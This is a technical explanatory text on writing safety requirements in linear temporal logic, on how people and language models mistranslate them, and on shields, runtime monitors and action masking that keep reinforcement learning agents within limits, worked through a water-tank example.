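A satisfiability checker searches for a run that makes the formula true. For the tank, it could return a run in which the level stays at 50 litres, the valve stays closed and nobody draws water. The check is good at finding contradictions. Suppose a program ignores the brackets on the right of the arrows and groups the third line as "((*open* ∧ X *close*) → XX *close*) ∧ XXX *close*". The valve must then be closed from step 3 on. The fourth line, grouped the same way, requires it to be open at those same steps. No run satisfies both, so the checker reports the conflict.

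The checker must also be given the relationships between propositions. *Open* and *close* are the tank's two actions, so exactly one of them is true at each step, but the formula doesn't enforce this, and a checker could return a run in which the valve is both open and closed. Writing ¬*open* instead of *close* prevents this.

Passing the check means only that at least one possible run satisfies the formula. If someone adds the requirements that the level stays above 60 litres and the valve never opens, a run in which nobody draws water satisfies the whole formula, but no controller can guarantee that nobody will draw water. Realisability is a stronger property: some controller can satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. Checking realisability for a physical system requires a model of the environment.

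The opposite check looks for a run that breaks the formula. If the author miscounts and writes G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → X *close*), no such run exists, because the right side only repeats part of the left. But the check can miss formulas that are trivial for physical reasons. A program that treats the level as an arbitrary number will find that 101 litres breaks G(level ≤ 100), so it will not warn that the formula is useless for a real tank that holds only 100 litres.

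An "if … then" line is also true when its condition never arises. A valve that never moves satisfies the three-second rule, so example runs without switching don't test the rule. A program can search for a run that satisfies the whole formula and in which the valve switches. If it finds none, the author has accidentally banned switching.

### How often people misread formulas

A formula can pass every automatic check and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people notice such errors when they review a formula. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities, to describe how a team could move in a game of capture the flag. Each of 62 participants judged 30 cases, deciding whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

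Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. Scores were not significantly better when the researchers translated the formula into English or drew it as a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. Participants tended to approve formulas, and when a formula allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This tendency is dangerous in a safety review because reviewers could approve a formula that permits unsafe behavior. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, although familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores.

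In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged whether a formula guaranteed a win in a similar game. One group only read the formula. A second group also had to draw example runs before answering, and a third did the same while a program rejected any run that broke the formula. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall score of 65% isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

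The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. Participants had to draw three winning runs before approving a formula, or one losing run before rejecting it. People in the second group who approved a formula that allowed a loss had often correctly drawn runs that satisfied it, but three winning runs do not rule out a losing one. One participant more usefully imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A reviewer of the tank formula can likewise imagine a controller designed to flood the house without breaking the formula. Such a controller would succeed immediately if the formula were G(level ≤ 100).

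Writing formulas is harder than reading them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) first collected typical mistakes from 90 students. They then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers who had worked with LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English sentences into LTL, the 57 students got 47% of the formulas wrong, the researchers 28%, and the students who reasoned aloud 47%. When translating LTL into English, the same groups made mistakes in 23%, 15% and 24% of cases. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". In the tank example, *high* → ¬*open* without G in front restricts only the first step.

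In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later found that the share of formulas written incorrectly ranged from 21% in one class of advanced students to 66% among beginners. Attendees at a research symposium on temporal logic got 34% wrong, although they may have rushed. The groups answered different selections of questions, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

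One typical mistake concerns the sentence "the red light is on exactly once". Many people write

F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*)

which means that at some step the light is on and from the next step it is off forever. This is true of a light that comes on at steps 2, 5 and 9, because step 9 meets the description. The formula restricts what follows the last time the light is on and leaves everything before it open. A correct version is

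¬*red* U (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*)

which also keeps the light off until that step. Fourteen people made this mistake in the later surveys, including some at the symposium.

Another mistake was to translate "the red light cannot stay on for three steps in a row" into a formula of the form G ¬XXX *red*, as beginners did in eleven answers. They seem to have taken XXX *red* to mean that the light is on throughout the next three steps. The formula forbids the light from being on at any step after the first three. The correct version, G ¬(*red* ∧ X *red* ∧ XX *red*), names each step. This is the same misreading that lets the tank's valve switch every second. In the earlier study, students with more training almost never made it, so practice seems to correct it.

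"Until" causes more persistent trouble. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, overlooked that "until" requires its second part to happen eventually. Specialists can also get it wrong. Greenman and colleagues list (G *red*) U ¬*red* as a common wrong answer and call it unsatisfiable, but it is true of any run in which the light is off at the first step, because the second part of the "until" then already holds. A satisfiability checker would accept the formula, but an example run in which the light starts on and later goes off would show that it is wrong.

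These surveys used short formulas about coloured lights and similar simple systems, and participants worked mostly without software tools. Tools would catch some of the errors, but real requirements are longer and would probably cause more.

### What language models get wrong

A language model can write the first draft of the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The weakest model, GPT 5-mini, was correct in 63% of attempts on average, and the strongest, GPT 5.2, in 83%. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current rates are probably higher. Some methods skip the formula and train the agent directly on constraints in ordinary language, but this leaves a reviewer without an exact statement to check.

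The models translated a requirement with several stopping conditions correctly every time, but succeeded in only 17% of attempts on a rule that allows a manual override except under two conditions, so length alone does not explain their failures. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held and left out what should happen when one did. It is easy to make the same mistake with the tank by translating "the valve may open except when the level is high" as G(¬*high* → *open*), which forces the valve open whenever the level is not high and still allows it to be open when the level is high. The correct formula is G(*high* → ¬*open*). LTL has no operator for "may", so an author expresses a permission by not forbidding the action.

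The models also did badly on a rule that only the person who started a group call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They got it right in 27% of attempts. The incorrect attempts often covered the speaker but not the listeners, or the reverse.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on 112 longer requirements from two spacecraft control systems. On its own, the model produced a formula equivalent to the experts' reference in 43.8% of cases. It found 98.5% of the basic statements, so most errors lay in how it combined them. The score rose to 88.4% when the model instead broke each requirement into a tree of smaller parts, which a fixed program checked and assembled into a formula. The researchers excluded requirements with explicit time limits because they considered these outside LTL. The results therefore do not cover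 rules like the tank's three-second rule, which fits into LTL because time in the example moves in one-second steps.

One published failure shows how much the judgment depends on the reference formula. The requirement says that when a certain navigation mode is valid, the output "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula requires this immediately, while the reference requires it eventually. The reference gives the system time to choose but sets no deadline, so a shield could enforce GPT-4o's version but not the reference. If the engineers had a particular delay in mind, neither formula states it.

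The other requirement is that an angle must be a weighted average of two sensor modules "unless" the system switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula translates "unless" as "until", so one of those two events must eventually happen. A spacecraft that uses both modules forever and always averages them correctly would violate the formula, even though it meets the requirement as written. Half of the students made the same mistake. GPT-4o's formula does not contain this mistake, but it was counted as wrong.

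A sentence can have several reasonable meanings. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 36 difficult sentences, supported by similar worked examples and a grammar checker. Half of the model's formulas matched the reference, and 63.9% matched either the reference or another plausible reading. For instance, "whenever a and b do not hold" could mean whenever both are false or whenever at least one is. Changing the worked example for this sentence also changed the model's formula. In a separate test, the model translated "the system shall eventually reach a safe state" as F *safe*, while the reference was G F *safe*, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state.

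A match therefore shows that the model's formula agrees with one earlier reader's interpretation. That reader may have chosen a meaning the requirement's author did not intend, or made a mistake. Stronger models will make fewer logical errors, but they cannot determine which of two reasonable meanings the author intended unless someone specifies it.

### Automatic repair

Some tools return error messages to the model so that it can revise its formula. This works well for correcting spelling and grammar but helps less with errors in meaning. On a set of 70 requirements, Andresel and colleagues found that feedback from a grammar checker raised the share of correct formulas from 50.0% to 52.8% for the largest of their four models. Adding similar worked examples instead raised it to 75.7%.

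Checking several requirements together can expose errors of meaning. The researchers entered three requirements that cannot all be met: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there is never a request". The checker still reported a conflict, but between "never a request" and "some request", which pointed to the faulty translation. Without the third requirement, the checker would have found no conflict, because a run without any requests satisfies the other two.

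Letting the model repair a conflict is risky. The easiest way to reconcile two requirements is to weaken one of them, and the model may weaken the one that prevents the accident. If the tank's owner asks for a level that is always above 60 litres and a valve that never opens, a person should look at the conflicting lines and decide which requirement to give up.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

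People who cannot read a formula can often tell whether a particular run is acceptable. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues on these misconceptions, describes a method that uses this ability. A language model proposes several formulas, and a program adds variants that contain typical human mistakes. The program then finds runs that satisfy one of two candidates but not the other. A person marks each run as acceptable or not, and the program discards the candidates that conflict with those judgments. If none remain, the program reports that instead of picking the least bad one.

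Their example is again the light that must be on in exactly one step. The candidates are the correct formula, which uses "until", and *red* ∧ F G ¬*red*, which means that the light is on at the first step and eventually stays off. A run in which the light is off, then on for one step, then off forever satisfies only the correct formula, while a run in which it is on for the first two steps and then off forever satisfies only the wrong one. A person can therefore choose the right formula by accepting the first run and rejecting the second, without reading the formulas.

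In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 judgements to work through three candidate formulas and 13 for nine. This is little work for a formula that will constrain a machine for years. The method also addresses the weakness that Hurley and colleagues observed, because the program finds the revealing runs and the person only has to judge them. However, it can only test differences between the candidates. If none of the candidates for the tank takes into account what happened before a restart, the person never sees a run that raises the issue.

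### Learning the constraint from demonstrations or alarms

If nobody can state the requirement, a program can try to infer it from people who already behave safely. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a method that records measurements such as speed and distance while an expert acts, then draws boxes around the combinations of values that occur. The method treats everything outside the boxes as forbidden and writes this as a formula that a person can read, made of conditions joined by "and" and "or".

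The first version of the formula contains many useless conditions, because experts also avoid places that don't interest them. The program therefore trains an agent with the formula and deletes conditions that the agent almost never violates. In a small navigation task, this reduced six conditions to one. The remaining condition marked an area that the expert had avoided even though the shortest route led through it.

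On recordings of German motorway traffic, agents trained with learned rules left the road less often and collided less often than agents trained with a hand-designed reward. As theoretical support, Baert and colleagues argue that the boxes together form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Two separate boxes do not form such a set, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

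The motorway formula shows what demonstrations can miss. It forbids driving below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 km/h), presumably because the recorded drivers rarely went slower, but this rule would be dangerous in a traffic jam. The formula also sets a minimum gap of 18.83 metres to the car in front, regardless of the car's own forward speed. At the highest speed the formula allows, a car covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. Another condition, which Baert and colleagues themselves call debatable, pushes the car towards the left lane. A reader can find these conditions in the formula and correct or delete them, whereas they would be much harder to see in a neural network.

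Many different constraints fit the same demonstrations. If a careful operator always keeps the tank between 40 and 60 litres, the program cannot infer from this whether 70 litres is dangerous or just unusual. The inferred rule also depends on the task. In simulated tests, a robot that had to reach a goal earned an average reward of 13.9 with constraints learned from that task, but only 0.5 with constraints learned from a box-pushing task, because these were too strict. Constraints learned from the goal task were too loose for the pushing task, where the violation score rose from about 26 to 55.

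The method also treats each moment separately, so it could not learn the tank's three-second rule unless the measurements already included the time since the last switch. Baert and colleagues name temporal logic as a future extension.

A designer can also start from a danger signal, such as an alarm that sounds when water reaches the overflow pipe. The signal sorts recorded runs into good and bad, and a program can search for a short formula that separates them. This requires recordings of failures, so it suits simulators and archives of past accidents better than a new machine. The alarm covers only the danger it was built for. A valve that wears out from constant switching never triggers it, so the learned formula would omit the three-second rule. The alarm also sounds several seconds after the decision to open the valve, so the program has to work out from the runs that this decision was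 the mistake.

### Rules of law that resist formalisation

Even carefully written laws vary in how easily they translate into formulas. Germany's road traffic regulations, which applied to the recorded motorway drivers, show how much this differs from rule to rule. The general limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas becomes G(*built-up* → speed ≤ 50), with exceptions for signs that set a different limit. The car can observe everything the formula mentions.

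Other rules need numbers that the law doesn't give. Drivers must normally keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A formula for this needs a reaction time for the rear driver and a braking strength for each vehicle. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, and the rear driver reacts after one second, the gap must be at least the distance travelled in that second. At the top speed in the learned motorway formula, this is 47 metres, two and a half times the 18.83 metres in the formula. The rule is easy to check once someone has chosen these numbers, but they must justify the choice because it interprets the law.

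Exceptions that call for judgement are harder to formalise. A driver may not brake hard in front of another vehicle without a compelling reason, and drivers need not keep right when traffic is dense enough to justify it. The first rule can be written as G(*hard braking* → *compelling reason*), which is short and faithful to the law. But the difficulty remains in the proposition *compelling reason*, because the labelling function must still classify a child, a dog or a plastic bag on the road as a compelling reason or not.

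Even with this method, it is hard to formalize the most general duty in the regulations, which is that road users must not hinder or inconvenience others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Whether a delay was avoidable depends on what else the driver could have done, so a recording of what happened is not enough to decide this. A designer can replace the duty with fixed rules, such as a minimum gap when merging, but these will forbid some considerate driving and permit some driving that a court would condemn. The designer can enforce the fixed rules automatically and have people review the cases that the rules do not settle.

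## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield allows an action only if the agent will still be able to meet every requirement afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea from ordinary control software to reinforcement learning. Before training begins, a computer builds the shield from a formula and a model of the environment, and the shield stays in place during training and use.

Blocking only the action that directly causes a violation would be too late. Once the agent has opened the tank's valve at 95 litres, it may have no safe choice left, so the computation must find every decision that can lead to such a state.

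### Computing the shield for the tank

The computation starts from the automaton for the formula. For the tank, this automaton has an error state and six ordinary states that record how long the valve has kept its setting.

The second input is the environment model. In the conference version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the tank into 100 one-litre bands and list the bands the water can reach within a second, without assigning probabilities. With the valve open, the water stays in its band or rises by one or two. With the valve closed, it stays or falls by one.

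Pairing every band with every automaton state gives 600 combinations. The error state and one extra state, for behaviour that the model rules out, bring the total to 602 positions in a game. In each round the agent opens or closes the valve, and an opponent then picks any change in level that the model permits. The opponent represents the water pressure and the people drawing water. The game treats them as an opponent because a hard guarantee has to cover the worst case, however unlikely it is.

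*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program solves this game backwards. The program starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state where the opponent can answer any action by the agent with a move that leads into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game.

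A reader can do the calculation for the tank by hand. The level is a whole number of litres, and the acceptable range is 1 to 99.

1. If the valve has been open for only one or two seconds, it must stay open. At 98 or 99 litres, another second can add 2 litres and take the level to 100 or more, so these states are lost. If the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, 1 litre is lost for the same reason.
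2. If the valve has been open for one second at 96 or 97 litres, the next second can lead to 98 or 99 with the valve still locked open. If it has been closed for one second at 2 litres, the next second can lead to 1 litre with the valve still locked closed. These states are lost too.
3. A third pass finds nothing to add.

Nine combinations of level and valve history are lost. All the others form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the requirements forever. Call this region W. In any state g of W, the shield allows

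{a : every state that the model permits after action a in g lies in W}

and this set always contains at least one action. The result for the tank fits in a small table:

| Valve history | Levels in the winning region | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| open for 1 second | 1 to 95 | open |
| open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 | open |
| open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | open up to 97, close from 4 |
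| closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 | close |
| closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 | close |
| closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | close from 2, open up to 93 |

The limits of 93 and 4 follow from the three-second rule. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres and raise the level from 93 to 99. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which can remove 3 × 1 = 3 litres and lower the level from 4 to 1. Once the valve has been open for three seconds, the agent decides one second at a time and can leave it open as long as the level is at most 97 litres. The hand-written conditions for the tank did not distinguish between switching the valve and leaving it as it was, and could leave the agent with no allowed action.

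The agent still receives a list of forbidden actions, but the shield recomputes it at every step, usually by looking up a table. At 50 litres, for example, the list is empty if the valve has kept its setting for a minute, and contains "close" if the valve opened a second ago. An agent trained with a method that supports only action lists can therefore satisfy a temporal logic formula, provided that the method accepts a new list at each step.

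### How much the shield restricts the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield computed in this way never allows a violation as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when necessary, meaning that in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

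The second proof is relative to the model, so a coarser model produces a stricter shield. Suppose the tank's model used ten bands of 10 litres and recorded only that an open valve can lift the water into the next band within a second. In the model, the water could then rise three bands in three seconds, so the shield would forbid opening the valve from 70 litres upwards instead of above 93. The tank would still be safe, but the agent could no longer try some filling levels that may save energy.

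The program has to solve one game for all the requirements together, because shields built separately for each requirement can conflict. In the tank example, a shield for the level limits alone allows "open" up to 97 litres, and a shield for the three-second rule alone allows it whenever the valve has been closed for long enough. If both let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, the level can be 99 a second later. The first shield then forbids "open" and the second forbids "close", so the agent has no allowed action.

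### Filtering before the choice or correcting it afterwards

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent the list of safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding lets the agent compare all the safe actions and choose one. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do this.

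Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and also with a trained agent that won't be retrained. The agent needs no information about the shield. The shield can replace an unsafe action with a fixed action or with the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

Suppose the agent chooses "open" at 96 litres, the shield closes the valve instead, and the heater then uses little energy. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn from this correction. It can record a punishment for "open", which teaches it to avoid the unsafe choice without ever causing an overflow. Or it can assign "open" the reward that resulted from closing the valve, in which case it may keep choosing "open" indefinitely and rely on the shield to correct it. Neither option guarantees that the trained policy is safe by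 itself, so the shield has to stay. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield carried out, because otherwise the agent learns a false connection between actions and results.

Learning can also suffer if the agent cannot see the shield's memory. Many algorithms are proven to converge to the best policy, assuming that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. That assumption fails for a tank controller without a timer, because whether the shield lets it close the valve depends on when the valve last switched.

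Adding the shield's state to the agent's input restores the Markov assumption, so every algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges here. The rule for choosing replacement actions must stay fixed during training, or the process changes while the agent is learning it. The agent can do without the extra input if the requirement concerns only single states and the latest observation determines the model's state, because the shield then needs no memory. Safety does not depend on any of this, because the shield blocks unsafe actions even if the agent lacks the input it needs and learns a poor policy.

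### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer:

| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
| robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | no violations, best route found in one of four set-ups |
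| car driving around a block | crashes into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without divers | not reported | no violations, similar scores |
| water tank | running dry, overflowing, switching too soon | under 1 second | best policy reached sooner |

On the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the smaller grid, the shielded robot and an unshielded one with an ordinary penalty for unsafe actions both reached the highest reward, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty never did. On the larger grid, the shielded robot found the best route only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones; otherwise, it learned a worse route. A shield guarantees safety whatever the training settings, but it does not guarantee good performance.

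The car moved 3 pixels per step on a 480-by-480-pixel square and could turn at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. With this input, the shield prevented every crash, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The agent was a neural network, but the time to compute the shield did not depend on the network's size, because the computation does not use the network's internals.

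In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen supply and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments for all three. The conference version replaces this game with a maze like the one in *Pac-Man*, where the agent must visit every square without meeting a ghost. The program computed the maze's shield in under 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

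The gains in learning speed are harder to interpret than the absence of violations. A robot that submits a ranking of three actions can update its estimates for up to four actions in one step, so part of its advantage on the grids may come from the extra updates. Könighofer and colleagues found a similar gain in a later demonstration, in which a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that their model assumed was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and needed a fraction of the training time, although the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. They also warn that a shield can slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalise.

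### Tools that build shields

Few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields, partly because the software for computing them did not connect to the software for training agents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents Tempestpy, a Python library that connects the two. Tempestpy works with Gymnasium, the interface that many training programs use for their environments, and Pranger and Könighofer tested it with the training library Stable-Baselines3.

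The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a limit on the acceptable risk. Before training, Tempestpy computes the risk of every action in every state of the model, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A limit of zero gives a shield like the one computed above for the tank, and higher limits give shields with probabilistic guarantees. A wrapper around the environment then either passes the list of safe actions to the agent or replaces the agent's unsafe choices. If no action meets the limit, the version that passes the list allows the least risky actions.

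The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. For the tank, this function would convert a gauge reading into a one-litre band. A mistake in the function is as dangerous as a mistake in the formula, since the shield would look up the safe actions for the wrong state.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide small grid worlds whose models the library generates automatically. In one, an opponent patrols a fixed route, but the shield treats it as an adversary that might do anything the model permits. With a risk limit of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal while avoiding the opponent, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture and its reward stayed low.

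For other environments, the main obstacle is now writing the model, followed by the model's size. Tempestpy stores every state separately, so it can handle only small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but thirty independent yes/no features already produce more than a billion. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the tank's heater.

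A large shield is also hard to review. A person can easily check the tank's six rows against common sense, but not a computer-generated table with millions of entries. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) address this by representing a shield's decisions as decision trees. While the agent is running, their method produces a small tree for the current situation that shows which actions are allowed and why the others are unsafe. In their experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields.

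### Requirements that a shield cannot enforce

A shield can be built from safety properties whose propositions take finitely many combinations of values, together with a model that covers the environment's behaviour. These properties can include deadlines, such as "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes".

The requirement must also be realisable. Suppose the tank contains 40 litres and must reach 60 within two minutes. An open valve may deliver only 1 litre per second while someone draws 1 litre per second, which keeps the level at 40. No controller can prevent this, so the computation finds no winning strategy from that state.

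Requirements that can each be met alone may also be impossible to meet together. Suppose the tank held only 7 litres. At 1 litre, leaving the valve closed could empty the tank, and opening it for three seconds could add 6 litres and make the tank overflow. The backward computation marks this state as lost. It then marks 2 litres with the valve closed, since that state can lead to 1 litre, and continues until it has marked every state. A designer who sees this result before building anything can make the requirements achievable again by reducing the minimum from three seconds to two or by buying a tank that holds 8 litres.

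Blocking actions is not always enough to enforce a liveness property, such as the requirement that a drone eventually reach its destination, with no deadline. A shield can block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as flying until the battery is too low. This is enough if the agent keeps trying every remaining action from time to time, as many agents do during training. But an agent that no longer explores could circle forever without doing anything the shield would block. The shield would then have to fly the drone itself, but without a deadline there is no last moment by which it must take over.

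### Monitors that halt a program and monitors that edit its actions

Computer security researchers studied the limits of such devices before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. One of his example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The policy's automaton has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

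Schneider derives the limits of these monitors from what they can observe. A monitor observes only one run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor has no information about future steps, so it must reject a run that currently breaks the policy even if later steps would repair it, since the program might stop before taking them. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

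Halting a program does not enforce every safety property. For example, a policy may require that no user wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the user goes on waiting. Halting would work if the policy counted the program's own steps instead of seconds. Similarly, the water in a tank keeps moving after the controller halts, so the tank needs a shield rather than a halting monitor.

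*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units", because the violation occurs when time passes, which no monitor can prevent. The paper proves exactly which policies a halting monitor can enforce. A program can always decide whether a policy is enforceable in this way if a finite automaton describes the policy, but no program can decide this in every case for policies that need an unlimited stack as memory.

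A monitor that could make the delivery itself could enforce the second policy. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can insert actions and hold them back. Such a monitor can store a program's actions, let the program continue as if they had run, and release them once the stored sequence satisfies the policy. For example, a policy might require any program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, and no halting monitor can enforce it exactly. A monitor that can hold actions back enforces it by storing everything until the program writes the record. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect and the policy holds trivially.

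Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for what they call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the actions it has stored. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. The liveness property "every file that the program opens is eventually closed" is not, because a program can keep opening a new file before closing the previous one. Some file is then open at every point after the start, so the monitor can never release the stored actions, even though the program eventually closes every file.

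The technique has little use for physical systems. A monitor cannot simulate opening a valve and then open it later, after seeing how the run develops, because the water level will have changed. Ligatti and colleagues give sending an email as another example, since the program may need the reply before it can continue. Delaying actions suits changes that stay inside a computer until someone confirms them, such as database updates.

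All these results assume that the monitored program cannot tamper with the monitor, so Schneider requires that the program have no write access to the automaton's memory. He also points out that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified, and a large system may have obscure ones. Both concerns apply to a shield around a learning agent, which may try actions that no human operator would consider.

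### Formulas about the past instead of a model

Varricchione and colleagues' pure-past action masking gives each action its own formula about the history. It needs no environment model and no game, but it does not look ahead. If the only condition for "open" were that the level is below 100 litres and the valve has been closed for three seconds, the agent could open the valve at 98 litres, and the tank could overflow a second later.

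A person had to write the limits of 93 and 4 into Varricchione and colleagues' tank conditions. Similarly, they prove that masks can restrict an agent in every way a shield can by starting from a finished shield and describing, for each action, the histories after which the shield allows it. The formulas may also refer to the current state of the environment model. Whoever writes the formulas has therefore already solved the game or has a shield to copy from.

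The two methods work well together when the shield is small. The table for the tank translates into two formulas, with Y for "one second ago":

- "open" is allowed if (*open* ∧ level ≤ 97) ∨ (*closed* ∧ Y *closed* ∧ Y Y *closed* ∧ level ≤ 93)
- "close" is allowed if (*closed* ∧ level ≥ 2) ∨ (*open* ∧ Y *open* ∧ Y Y *open* ∧ level ≥ 4)

In every state of the winning region, these conditions allow exactly the actions that the shield allows. A cheap controller can evaluate them every second, and a reviewer can read them. Masks built without a model are best suited to requirements in which the forbidden action is itself the violation, such as serving a guest a second drink. No earlier decision can force the robot to serve, so the mask only needs to check what has already happened.

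### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee no longer holds when the environment behaves in a way the model does not allow, for instance when the tank's inflow rises to 3 litres per second. A shield also cannot protect against a danger that the model omits, or against a camera that fails to recognise an obstacle.

A shield that follows the standard construction literally would also stop blocking actions as soon as the environment contradicted the model, when the tank most needs protection. The construction counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the agent, because the agent is responsible only for environments that match the model. Once the level has risen by 3 litres in a second, the game moves to the extra state among the tank's 602 and stays there. The agent can then no longer lose, so every action counts as safe.

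Because the shield already compares each observation with the model, an engineer can have it raise an alarm at the first mismatch and hand control to a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action still available. If the tank's valve opened a second ago and the level is already 97 litres, closing the valve now wears it out, but leaving it open may flood the house. The formula gives both violations equal weight, so the owner has to decide in advance which requirement the fallback should break.

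Widening the bounds in the model also helps, and the designer can calculate how much this restricts the agent. If the model allows an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, three seconds can add 9 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. The agent loses three litres of its range, but the guarantee still holds if the maximum inflow rises by 50%. In a larger system, adding the same margin to every uncertain quantity may leave the agent with very few allowed actions.

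## Constraining continuous quantities such as speed and distance

A shield can give the agent a new list of forbidden actions at every step, but only if there are finitely many actions. Suppose the tank's owner installs a valve that lets in any amount of water from 0 to 2 litres per second, and drops the three-second rule. When the tank holds 98.5 litres, the agent can let in at most 0.5 litres during the next second to keep the level at or below 99. Infinitely many inflows are then forbidden, so no list can contain them all, but the inequality inflow > 0.5 covers every one.

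Krasowski and colleagues therefore describe safety with a function φ. φ(s, a) is 1 if a program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. For the new valve and limits of 1 and 99 litres, φ is 1 whenever

2 − level ≤ inflow ≤ 99 − level

The upper bound allows for a second in which nobody draws water, and the lower bound allows for one in which someone draws a full litre. At every level from 1 to 99, some inflow between 0 and 2 satisfies both bounds, so the agent always has a safe action.

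In more complicated systems, φ may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Like a shield, it accepts an action only if every state the action can lead to is safe and has at least one action that φ accepts.

According to *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024), verifying the finished policy once, before using it, rarely works for vehicles because the designer would have to foresee every traffic situation and repeat the verification after each update to the policy. A program that evaluates φ while the car is driving only has to check the current situation.

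### Replacing, projecting or masking an unsafe action

Suppose the agent wants to let in 1.7 litres at a level of 98.5, where only 0 to 0.5 is safe. There are three ways to prevent this:

- Replacement carries out some other safe action, either a random one between 0 and 0.5 or a fixed fallback such as 0.
- Projection carries out the closest safe action, 0.5.
- Masking limits the agent's choice in advance. Krasowski and colleagues do this by shrinking the full range of actions onto the safe range, so that 1.7 out of 2 becomes 0.425 out of 0.5.

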